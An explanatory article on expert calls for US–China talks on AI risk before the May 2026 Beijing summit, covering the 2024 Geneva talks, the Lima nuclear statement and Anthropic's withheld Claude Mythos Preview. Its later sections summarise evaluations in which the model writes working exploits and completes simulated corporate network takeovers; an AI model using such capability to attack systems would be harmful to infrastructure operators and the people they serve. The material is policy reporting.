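# Expert calls for US–China talks on AI risk before the May 2026 Beijing summit

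## The Beijing summit and the calls for talks on AI risk

US President Donald Trump paid a state visit to China from 13 to 15 May 2026 and held talks with President Xi Jinping in Beijing on the 14th and 15th. In the weeks before the visit, policy analysts in both countries urged the two governments to open official talks on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). The United States and China lead the world in building AI models and compete intensely over them. Their officials had previously met only once to discuss AI risk, in Geneva in May 2024, and that meeting achieved little. Some analysts wanted a standing dialogue between the governments or an emergency line for AI accidents. Others wanted specialists to share methods for testing models before release, and a few thought the rivalry would make any such effort fail.

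Trump's visit came about six weeks late. He had first planned to be in Beijing from 31 March to 2 April, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump to visit China in May after Iran war postponed trip* (2026), for the first state visit to China by a US president since his own in 2017. He postponed it to stay in Washington during the war that the United States and Israel had begun against Iran on 28 February. *After delay due to Iran war, Trump will travel to Beijing* (Madhani, 2026) describes how Trump had also pressed China and other countries to send warships to the Strait of Hormuz, an oil route that Iran had effectively closed, and for a while tied his travel plans to Beijing's answer. The White House announced the new dates on 25 March, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs confirmed the visit on 11 May in *U.S. President Donald J. Trump to Pay a State Visit to China* (2026).

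The delay probably changed what the leaders discussed. On the original schedule, Trump would have been home before most of the alarm over Claude Mythos, a model that the US company Anthropic withheld from public release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Before parity*, an April essay in China Books Review, described a summit whose prospects had been shrinking until Mythos gave it a new purpose.

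Even so, most of the agenda concerned other matters, including trade, Taiwan and Iran. During the 2025 trade war, US tariffs had passed 140 per cent and China had restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets, missiles and electronics. A truce from October 2025 still held. According to Rapp and Yoeli (2026), in *Trump–Xi summit will be about managing US–China rivalry, not resolving it*, US officials hoped to secure a steady flow of rare earths, a "board of trade" for non-sensitive sectors, and Chinese purchases of goods such as soybeans, liquefied gas and Boeing aircraft. Xi's first priority was Taiwan, which China considers its territory. The Trump administration had approved $11 billion of arms for the island but had not delivered them. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian called Taiwan "the very core of China's core interests" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry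 Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on May 7, 2026*, 2026). Iran was an awkward subject for both leaders. By May the US Navy was blockading the Strait of Hormuz and intercepting tankers bound for China, as Rush Doshi, who had led AI negotiations with China under President Joe Biden, pointed out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *At the Trump-Xi Summit, China Will Have the Upper Hand*.

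It is harder to say how much room that left for AI. Rapp and Yoeli thought officials wanted a communication channel and would leave the competition itself alone. Two US officials told Reuters that Trump would put AI at the forefront of the talks, which Reuters called a first, but they thought substantive commitments were unlikely. Republic World ran the Reuters story, from the same day, as *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves*. The two accounts are compatible if AI was a prominent topic but officials were asking for little.

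### How AI reached the agenda

The first public sign came on 24 April, when a US Treasury official told the media that AI would be on the summit agenda and that the two sides would discuss AI safety and threats from non-state actors, such as gangs and terrorist cells. *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a Geopolitechs essay by a participant in unofficial US–China exchanges, describes the official's statement. MeriTalk reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was organising the summit on the American side, confirmed this to the Wall Street Journal that month.

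On 6 May the Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the two governments were weighing official discussions on AI. Reuters relayed the story that day but could not immediately verify it. According to The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*, the discussions would be a series of regular meetings. They would cover AI models that behave unexpectedly, autonomous weapons, and attacks by non-state actors using powerful open-source tools, which anyone can download and alter. Bessent was leading for the United States. China had yet to name his counterpart, though its vice finance minister, Liao Min, had taken part in discussions about setting up the talks. Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders' summit* adds that analysts had raised the possibility of an AI hotline between senior leaders.

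The Journal reported that the governments were still considering whether to put AI on the agenda, although Bessent had told the paper in April that it was already there. Perhaps the doubt concerned only the formal agenda, which the two presidents had final say over.

A Reuters reporter raised the Journal's story at Lin Jian's briefing on 7 May and asked who would lead the discussions for China. Lin replied that the two countries were in communication about the visit, and that on the specific question he had "no information to offer at the moment", according to the transcript from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. He neither confirmed nor denied the plan for discussions. Liu Pengyu, the spokesman of the Chinese embassy in Washington, had been more forthcoming in the Journal's story, saying that China was ready to communicate about reducing AI risks.

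US officials briefed reporters on Sunday 10 May, and two outlets reported the remarks slightly differently. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) quotes an official who hoped to open a conversation and "see if we should establish a channel of communication". The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports the official as saying, without the "see if", that the two sides should establish one. The official also told reporters that the channel's formality was "yet to be determined".

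By 13 May, a source briefed on China's outreach had told Reuters that China itself had suggested a formal mechanism led by Bessent and Liao. If that is right, the Chinese government was much keener than Lin's answer implied, but the claim rests on one unnamed source. The choice of two finance officials lowered expectations, because neither ministry specialises in AI. It may have been made for convenience, since Bessent was already running the summit. He had also warned that AI could launch large-scale attacks on American banks.

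Melanie Hart of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told Axios she would judge whether China was serious by whether its technical experts took part. In the Biden years, she said, Beijing had often sent foreign ministry officials without such expertise, mainly to gather information about the United States. By that test, one cannot judge a channel between two finance ministries without knowing who else will take part.

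Aalok Mehta, who directs the Wadhwani AI Center, told the Los Angeles Times that "almost no" US policymakers backed formal discussions with China on AI governance. Some supported talks once the plan was public. Semafor quoted the Republican senator James Lankford in favour of a dialogue that could lead to "some kind of international agreement", while the Democrat Richard Blumenthal doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and feared intellectual property theft.

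### The fears that AFP reported

The news agency AFP summarized the case for talks that week in a report carried by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Its main claim was that Trump and Xi, despite their rivalry, both feared that AI could help people design biological weapons and hack into national infrastructure. Policy experts wanted the leaders to discuss how to contain such risks, and one of their ideas was a hotline for defusing AI crises.

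The three people AFP interviewed expected rather different things. Michael Jinghan Zeng, a professor at City University of Hong Kong, saw a shared worry about where the "AI arms race" was heading and whether it might slip out of control. He thought both sides understood the need for guardrails, and that Trump and Xi could "commit to some rhetorical signal" in Beijing as a basis for later cooperation. That modest step would repeat, on a wider subject, what Xi and Biden did in 2024, when they agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

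Chen Liang, founder of Strategic Times Consulting, expected no "dramatic breakthroughs". He thought the visit would deserve attention if the leaders managed to shelve the most sensitive issues and set up "rule-based tracks" for cooperation. He expected competition to stay stiff in fields such as AI chips, which affect both countries' core interests.

Grace Shao, an analyst of Chinese AI who writes the newsletter AI Proem, made an economic argument that did not depend on fears of a bioweapon. She thought a full separation was unrealistic in the near term because the people, money and supply chains behind AI run through both countries. Leadership in AI would shape the next decade of growth, she argued, so it was in everyone's interest for the two powers to agree on "sensible guardrails".

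AFP reported these hopes alongside several ongoing disputes. The White House had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" theft of US technology through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Beijing rejected the accusation. The United States barred Chinese firms from buying the most advanced chips from the US company Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, joined Trump's delegation at the last minute. China had just blocked US company Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI agent startup with Chinese founders. China might also use its hold on rare earths as leverage at the summit.

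The claim that these fears are shared is stronger than the evidence for it. AFP took its bioweapon example from an article by Chris McGuire, an American at the Council on Foreign Relations, who also wrote there that China had little willingness to make and keep strong safety commitments. AFP's report quotes no Chinese official on either fear. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, provides somewhat better evidence. Just before the summit, the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, named AI safety risks as a challenge common to both countries, and China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, spoke of the need to "check brakes before setting off". These sources are official or close to official, but they were discussing AI risk in general.

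### What kinds of talks the analysts wanted

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. In a Track 1 dialogue, officials speak for their governments. In a Track 2 dialogue, scholars, former officials and people from companies speak for themselves, and often report back to their governments afterwards. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of a typical Track 2 dialogue, four days of off-the-record discussion in Beijing in October 2025, the eighth round in its series. Because these meetings commit nobody, participants can try out ideas that an official could not voice. The meetings can also help prepare official talks. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, credit a series that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University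 had run since 2019 with helping to lay the groundwork for the Geneva talks.

Track 2 talks, the unofficial exchanges between experts, were active in the spring of 2026. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe a six-day trip to Shanghai and Beijing in late April, during which they spoke at two conferences and met privately with researchers, officials and company representatives. They discussed loss of control, the danger that people can no longer reliably oversee or correct an AI system. But experts cannot staff a hotline or promise that a ministry will answer it. Nearly all the analysts wanted to revive Track 1, the official talks between governments, which had not covered AI since 2024.

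Talks can also have different aims, such as confidence-building measures or arms control. A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as notifying the other side of an accident or exchanging data, that makes rivals less likely to misread each other. It doesn't limit capabilities, so two countries that set up a hotline can keep all their weapons and models. Arms control means agreed limits on weapons or capabilities, usually with some way to check that each side complies. Such checks are contentious for AI. Geopolitechs describes a worry among Chinese experts that inspectors would need a model's training data and code, and that joint tests could become a cover for spying.

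Most analysts wanted less than the Los Angeles Times suggested when it described talks on AI rules as designing "some kind of arms control agreement". Kyle Chan of Brookings asked for official channels, nonbinding guidelines and limited sharing of information about incidents, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI suggested a "no-blame" hotline for suspected AI incidents. These are confidence-building measures. *Before parity* went further, proposing the principle that defenders should get time to catch up when a new model leaps past a defined capability threshold. A government that accepted this principle would be restraining itself, though the essay proposes no inspections.

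Calls for talks began before Mythos. In January, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, argued for diplomacy on AI risk in Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, naming new bioweapons and cyberattacks on infrastructure among the dangers. At Davos that month, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for reviving the Track 1 dialogue.

Most of the other proposals appeared in the week before the talks. Two came from Xiao (2026), deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, and Sun Chenghao, who also works there. Another came from Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai. In Washington, the Carnegie Endowment published Singer's *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026). By then the Treasury had already said that AI was on the agenda, so these proposals are unlikely to have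 put it there. They argued over what the talks should cover. Xinhua's *China, US agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) confirmed on 19 May that the two governments had agreed at the summit to hold a dialogue.

| Date (2026) | Author | Request |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Jake Sullivan, in Asialink | Diplomacy on AI risk while both countries go on competing for the lead |
| April | *Before parity*, in China Books Review | Principles of restraint, including time for defenders to catch up with a new model |
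| By 8 May | Kyle Chan, quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander | Official channels, nonbinding guidelines and limited sharing about incidents |
| 8 May | MacCarthy and Schonander | A government dialogue that builds common understanding and negotiates no specific outcomes |
| 11 May | Xiao | Narrow technical exchanges, crisis exercises and a way to communicate about AI incidents |
| 11–12 May | Sun Chenghao, in AI Safety in China | Wider and more detailed commitments to human control of nuclear weapons |
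| May, before the summit | Chris McGuire, for the Council on Foreign Relations | A dialogue on safety alone, together with tighter controls on chip exports |
| 13 May | Kwan Yee Ng, in Republic World | A no-blame hotline for suspected AI incidents |
| 13 May | Singer | Talks on how to test models for extreme risks, with no easing of chip controls in return |
| 13 May | Kelly and colleagues | A structured dialogue on loss of control |
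| 14 May | Cai Cuihong, in AI Safety in China | Reciprocal exchanges on a few high-risk issues, within a global framework open to developing countries |

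## The Geneva talks of May 2024 and the nuclear statement that followed

In 2026, analysts were calling for a second attempt at US–China talks on AI risk. The first attempt had begun with a summit between Biden and Xi on 15 November 2023 in Woodside, California. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) contains one sentence on AI, in which the two leaders affirmed that their governments should talk about the risks of advanced AI systems. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called this a modest result because the form and substance of the talks remained unclear.

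Julian Gewirtz, a former senior director for China on Biden's National Security Council, recalled in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing at first had no interest in talks on AI. Chinese officials resented US export controls, which keep the most advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment from Chinese buyers. He thought they changed their minds once they saw that other countries expected the two AI powers to show leadership and that China would give up little by talking. The South China Morning Post (2024) reported a US official telling reporters that the US approach to AI would be more credible abroad if others saw Washington engaging seriously with China on safety. Both governments therefore had a reason to meet even if they expected little from the meeting.

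Shortly before the talks, US officials said to expect an exchange of views and no joint statement, according to Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss ‘AI Risk’* (2024). They ruled out joint research and said that US "technology protection policies", which include the export controls, were not up for negotiation. The Chinese foreign ministry announced a looser agenda, which it said both sides had agreed on. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), the agenda had three items: the technological risks of AI, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", a phrase that could cover chips.

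### Seven hours in Geneva

About nine officials from each side met in a Geneva hotel on 14 May 2024 and talked for seven hours, according to The Japan Times (2024). Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American delegation. Their Chinese co-chair was Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania.

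Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the US delegation arrived with high hopes and soon lost them. The Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Chris McGuire, who led AI policy towards China on Biden's National Security Council, blames the choice of delegates. He writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the United States sent leading technical experts, while China sent diplomats who complained about chips. Singer likewise thinks the two sides came to discuss different things.

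McGuire's description is too simple. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024) lists six Chinese bodies that took part. Two were the foreign ministry and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office, but the others were the science ministry, the industry ministry, the state planning commission and the internet regulator. The list doesn't name the delegates, so it doesn't show how much they knew about AI. The mismatch is clearest between the heads of the delegations, who were two technology officials on the US side and a specialist in relations with North America on the Chinese side.

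Sullivan's comments to the Los Angeles Times suggest why the Chinese side turned to chips. He said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". He also thought they found extreme risks abstract, and that fewer of them believed artificial general intelligence (AI able to do any intellectual task a person can) was close or even the goal. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubted Chinese claims to be uninterested in this goal. He said Chinese technologists followed American work closely, and that China trailed because it lacked computing power, not by choice.

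If Remler is right, the Chinese delegates may have been playing down risks they understood. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment gave ChinaTalk an account that lends some support to Sullivan's view. In September 2025, more than a year after Geneva, people involved in Chinese policy told him that AI safety was on their government's agenda but that the government had not yet formed a view on it. A government without a settled view would have had little to offer in a detailed conversation about runaway AI in 2024, whatever its engineers knew.

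The Chinese government's summary of the talks, which Geopolitechs translated, describes a professional and constructive exchange in which China backed a leading role for the United Nations and took "a stern stance" on US restrictions. The American summary leaves out the restrictions but mentions that the United States raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China), which the Chinese summary omits.

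Chinese state media presented the talks more positively. *Talks open window for cooperation* (Xu and Yang, 2024), in China Daily, reported that experts saw the meeting as a positive sign and said it had created a new platform. In Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), experts argued that China was open to cooperation and that American "hegemony" was undermining it. On this view, raising the export controls was not a diversion, because they were themselves the obstacle to cooperation on AI. But neither article is a participant's account, and the description of how the talks went wrong comes from former US officials and the four unnamed attendees.

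### Military AI or frontier models

Later writers disagree about the subject of the Geneva talks. MacCarthy and Schonander wrote in May 2026 that the talks had focused on military applications of AI, and they repeated this in July in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). Singer and McGuire write that the United States tried to discuss the most extreme or most widely shared risks of AI.

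The records from 2024 fit the second description better. The White House described the subject as "AI risk and safety", and a US official said beforehand that the talks would emphasise advanced systems, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024). Neither government listed its defence ministry among the participants. In their briefing, the US officials grouped the talks with civilian efforts such as the Bletchley Declaration from Britain's 2023 AI safety summit. They did not mention the American campaign for responsible military use of AI, which about 53 countries, but not China, had joined.

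The same official told reporters that the American delegation would raise concerns about the Chinese military's growing use of AI, and The Japan Times reported that both sides stressed their wish to prevent a computer from starting a nuclear war. So the talks covered AI risk in general, including military uses. MacCarthy and Schonander may have been thinking of the unofficial Brookings–Tsinghua meetings that preceded Geneva, which concerned AI in national security.

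### The statement on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents on 16 November 2024 in Lima, Peru. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The same words appear in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

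The sentence does not mention AI, but it appears in a paragraph about AI, and Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) made the meaning explicit by adding "instead of AI". The sentence covers only the decision to use the weapons. The Los Angeles Times later described an accord to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which is much broader because it also includes the sensors that warn of an attack and the networks that carry orders. Under the Lima wording, either country could use AI in those sensors and networks, or to advise the leader who decides.

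The statement is also not binding. Sullivan told reporters in Lima that the American readout would present it as an agreement, but the verb in the readout is "affirmed", and each government issued its own text. Neither text defines human control or provides any way to check it. Sullivan distinguished the statement from arms control, which he said concerns how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). MacCarthy and Schonander go further, arguing that each country had its own reasons to keep humans in charge and would have done so regardless of the other, so the negotiators settled only when and where to announce it.

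That helps explain why the two governments could agree. Sullivan said he saw no imminent risk that anyone would give AI control of nuclear weapons, so neither side had to give up a plan. The statement also left China free to develop AI as it liked and required no inspections.

The agreement still took more than a year to negotiate, Sullivan wrote in a 2025 Project Syndicate essay that Asialink republished in January 2026. He said this was because Chinese officials were sceptical of American proposals for reducing risk, and because agreeing with the United States would show a difference between China and Russia, which had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies. At the Lima briefing, a reporter pointed out that weeks or months earlier China had refused to sign a document from a meeting in Seoul that ruled out AI in nuclear launches. Sullivan replied, "We did not have this agreement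 at Woodside. We had this agreement today," but would not say what had changed.

A narrower format may have helped. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, mentions in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that the two governments launched a working group on nuclear command and control issues in 2024. He does not say that this group prepared the Lima statement, but if it did, officials made more progress on one question than they had in Geneva on AI risk as a whole.

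### A first step or an exception

Sullivan valued the statement because it had been made at all. He called it "a breaking of the seal" and argued in his essay that it had shown the two AI superpowers could manage risks together while competing hard. He wanted sustained, senior-level diplomacy to build on it, but he did not expect that diplomacy to copy nuclear arms control. Inspectors cannot count algorithms the way they count missiles, and the same model can speed up research or help to kill people. Private companies build the technology in the United States, some of the danger comes from terrorists or from the AI systems themselves, and experts disagree about how far and how fast AI will advance. Sullivan saw these difficulties as a reason to start at once, since nuclear arms control had taken years to devise.

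McGuire calls the statement sensible and important but says it is not a template. Nuclear weapons, he writes, are "likely a class of one", because there is no other military capability for which both countries would willingly forgo the advantages of AI. Unlike the nuclear statement, AI safety agreements would probably also constrain China's AI development.

The Lima texts partly support McGuire. Right after the nuclear sentence, the White House reported that the leaders had stressed the need to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". The leaders went no further on military uses of AI beyond nuclear weapons, and this statement contains no specific commitment. China's foreign ministry spokesperson included a similar sentence, but the ministry's main readout omits it. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* prints that readout beside the American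 one.

On the other hand, China agreed to the nuclear statement after recently refusing to sign a document on the same subject, and doing so possibly strained its relations with Russia. This is evidence that patient negotiation can change a Chinese position, though only on a point that didn't require China to give up any capability. Kimmel's small 2026 survey suggests that practitioners seldom expect this to happen. He asked seven former US officials with experience of talks with China to rate twelve topics for an AI dialogue. Only nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software were rated more likely than not to allow a productive dialogue. Six people from unofficial dialogues and AI safety work were more hopeful about nearly every topic. All thirteen were Kimmel's contacts or people they referred, so the numbers are only a rough guide.

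### Why the talks lapsed, and the lessons drawn in 2026

When a reporter in Lima asked whether Trump would carry out the AI agreement, Sullivan said he had no assurances. During the transition he urged the incoming team to continue the dialogue and found them uninterested. According to Gewirtz, Vice President JD Vance and other senior officials openly mocked the idea of AI safety, which ruled out talks on it. The US was therefore the reluctant side in 2025, whatever China might have wanted. But the two governments had already gone without a second round during Biden's last eight months in office after Geneva. That may have been partly because of the first round's poor results and the approaching US election.

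Analysts in 2026 drew much the same lesson about the agenda. Singer, McGuire, and MacCarthy and Schonander all wanted talks confined to safety, with export controls kept out. Singer warned in particular against "chips for safety", a trade of looser controls for Chinese safety commitments, which he noted had already been rejected in 2024. But a narrow agenda works only if both sides accept it. US officials had also declared their technology policies off limits before Geneva, and the Chinese delegation raised them anyway. Kimmel makes the more practical suggestion of leaving export controls to the economic channels that already discuss them, so that Chinese officials have somewhere else to press the complaint.

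MacCarthy and Schonander also thought both governments should pair senior officials with technical experts, so that neither delegation would again lack counterparts. Singer believed this had become easier because Chinese institutions had begun to take extreme risks seriously. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, had developed its own tests for these risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results resembled his company's. An American delegation could now discuss such risks in detail if Beijing sent the people who ran the tests.

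## The limited release of Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, and said it did not plan to release it publicly. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company gave it to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems before other developers produced equally capable models. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander called the announcement the "turning point" for the movement to restart US–China talks. The announcement and the Treasury's statement that AI would be on the summit agenda were only seventeen days apart.

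### What the model did in tests

Anthropic's main claim was that its researchers had used Mythos to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Zero-day vulnerabilities are flaws unknown to the software's makers and not yet fixed. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and used in firewalls. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. According to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the whole OpenBSD search cost under $20,000 and also produced several dozen other findings.

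The bigger change was in exploits, the code that turns a flaw into an attack. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the Firefox browser, which Firefox's makers then fixed. When researchers asked Opus 4.6 to write exploits for these flaws, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos produced 181 working exploits in the same experiment. A month earlier, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, which was reassuring for defenders, but this was not true of Mythos. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

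Carlini and colleagues say they did not train Mythos specifically for hacking, and that the skills came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision. If that is right, any company that keeps improving its coding models may end up with a similar hacking tool, even without trying to build one.

Outsiders could check little of this in April. Over 99 per cent of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld the details and published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports, which will let readers confirm later that it had those reports at the time. Security contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89 per cent of cases.

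*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that Mythos succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested Mythos on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

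However, the simulated network was an easy target because no defenders were watching it and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but could not say how the model would do against well-defended ones. Mythos also failed a second simulation, centred on equipment that runs industrial plants, although it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network.

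By May the AI Security Institute had tested a newer version of Mythos that overcame that failure. The new version finished the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10, according to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. In February the institute had estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both exceeded that trend.

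Some security specialists thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos's cyber capabilities, so the research group Epoch AI collected the public evidence in June. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of writing exploits, and put Mythos roughly seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Epoch was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. In May, serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations were 262 per cent above their 2025 level, but Anthropic was also paying for far more searching than anyone had done before. In curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had already used other AI scanners, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

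An attacker needs to find a flaw and then exploit it. If earlier models could already do much of the finding, Mythos added the missing ability by being much better at exploiting flaws. In that case, the alarm in April was reasonable even if Anthropic overstated how much Mythos had improved at finding them.

### Who received the model

Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing. Its eleven launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations joined them. They could use Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own software and in open-source code. In return, they were to share what they learned with one another as far as they could. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

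Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free usage. Once that ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) of input and $125 per million of output. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. By then the first group had found over 10,000 serious flaws, and checking, reporting and repairing them had become the slow part of the work.

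No Chinese institution took part. Anthropic had stopped serving Chinese-controlled companies in 2025, citing US national security, and in its April announcement it called Mythos another reason why the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". Chinese users still benefited, because a repair to the Linux kernel protects everyone who installs it. But nobody was using Mythos to check software that only Chinese banks or utilities run.

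Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks* relays a New York Times account of a closed-door Track 2 dialogue in Singapore, hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, at which a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic staff for access to the model. The company refused. The request alarmed officials at the White House National Security Council, and US officials told the Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved it. They may be right, but the claim comes from the US side, and a researcher worried about Chinese banks would have had reason to ask without instructions from Beijing.

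### Reactions in China

The first Chinese commentary was mostly about business. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated reactions from April, found slightly grudging respect and few loud doubts about Anthropic's claims, although some Chinese users call Claude the "anti-China AI". The technology site GeekPark defended the decision to withhold the model. Its sister publication Founder Park was more cynical, suggesting that Anthropic could warn about dangerous hackers and then collect "protection money" from companies that wanted to use Mythos for defense. It also predicted trouble for laboratories that trail the leaders, because they cannot train on the best models' outputs, or even learn much about how those models work, if the models are no longer sold to the public.

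Security arguments soon became more prominent. The market research firm IDC China warned before the summit that excluding Chinese companies could open a "generational gap" between Chinese and Western cyber defences, as Republic World reported. In June, Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360 and a member of China's top political advisory body, compared Mythos to a "cyber nuclear weapon" and said that China must build its own. He nevertheless called Project Glasswing "astute", according to OODA Loop's *China’s cybersecurity industry needs its own Mythos model, 360 founder warns*. His main worry was what he called "one-way transparency", which Quartz (2026) explains as Americans being able to probe Chinese systems at will while China could not probe theirs.

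By August, officials in Beijing also saw models like Mythos as possible offensive weapons and questioned why Anthropic denied China access to them for normal purposes, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*. In September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Mythos and a version of GPT-5.5 as risks to China's critical infrastructure. Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not accuse anyone of having used either model against China. Chen's first warning was about the use of generative AI to spread political rumours and threaten the country's "ideological security".

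Chinese officials also seemed to want more caution at home. They had discussed the risks of increasingly powerful models with Alibaba and other developers. In the summer, Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster and often used to signal official thinking, proposed that access to future models should depend on how powerful and risky they are, an approach similar to the one Anthropic had taken in April.

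### The change of opinion in Washington

The Trump administration had shown little interest in AI safety during 2025, and its relations with Anthropic were bad. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to drop limits on using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Even so, Anthropic was discussing Mythos's abilities with US officials when it announced the model.

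Banks and governments worldwide rushed to strengthen their defences in response to the announcement. Bessent warned of attacks on American banks, which may help explain why the Treasury was so interested in a dialogue about AI.

Officials also began to consider reviewing powerful models before their release. By the week of the summit, according to Reuters, the administration had "only recently shifted" towards safety vetting. Geopolitechs argued that this could increase American interest in talks with China, because reviews would delay US models and give Chinese developers time to catch up, so Washington would want Beijing to impose similar checks. By July Trump had signed an executive order setting up a framework for AI companies to work with the government on the risks of their models. He remained wary of going much further, telling reporters on 29 July that he didn't want restrictions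 to leave the United States behind China.

In June the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued a rare joint warning that frontier models would transform attack and defence within months. Newsweek's *Why the AI Nightmare Is a Dream Come True* (2026) connected the warning to fears about Mythos, which it said had been able "in certain contexts" to penetrate some of the most secure networks of the US National Security Agency (NSA). It is unclear from this phrase how realistic those contexts were.

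### From Mythos to talks

The argument that Mythos made talks necessary, which Geopolitechs set out most fully before the summit, can be put in four steps:

1. Models like Mythos can attack software that banks, utilities and governments use all over the world, so Chinese and American infrastructure are both exposed.
2. Other developers, some of them Chinese, will soon have models as capable.
3. Criminals and terrorists will then get the capability from whichever country guards it less, and restrictions in the other country will achieve little.
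4. Each government therefore has an interest in the other's restrictions, and they have to talk to arrange them.

The public tests show this exposure only for poorly defended systems. A large bank with a security team is a harder target than the British institute's simulated company, but a small hospital or water utility may not be.

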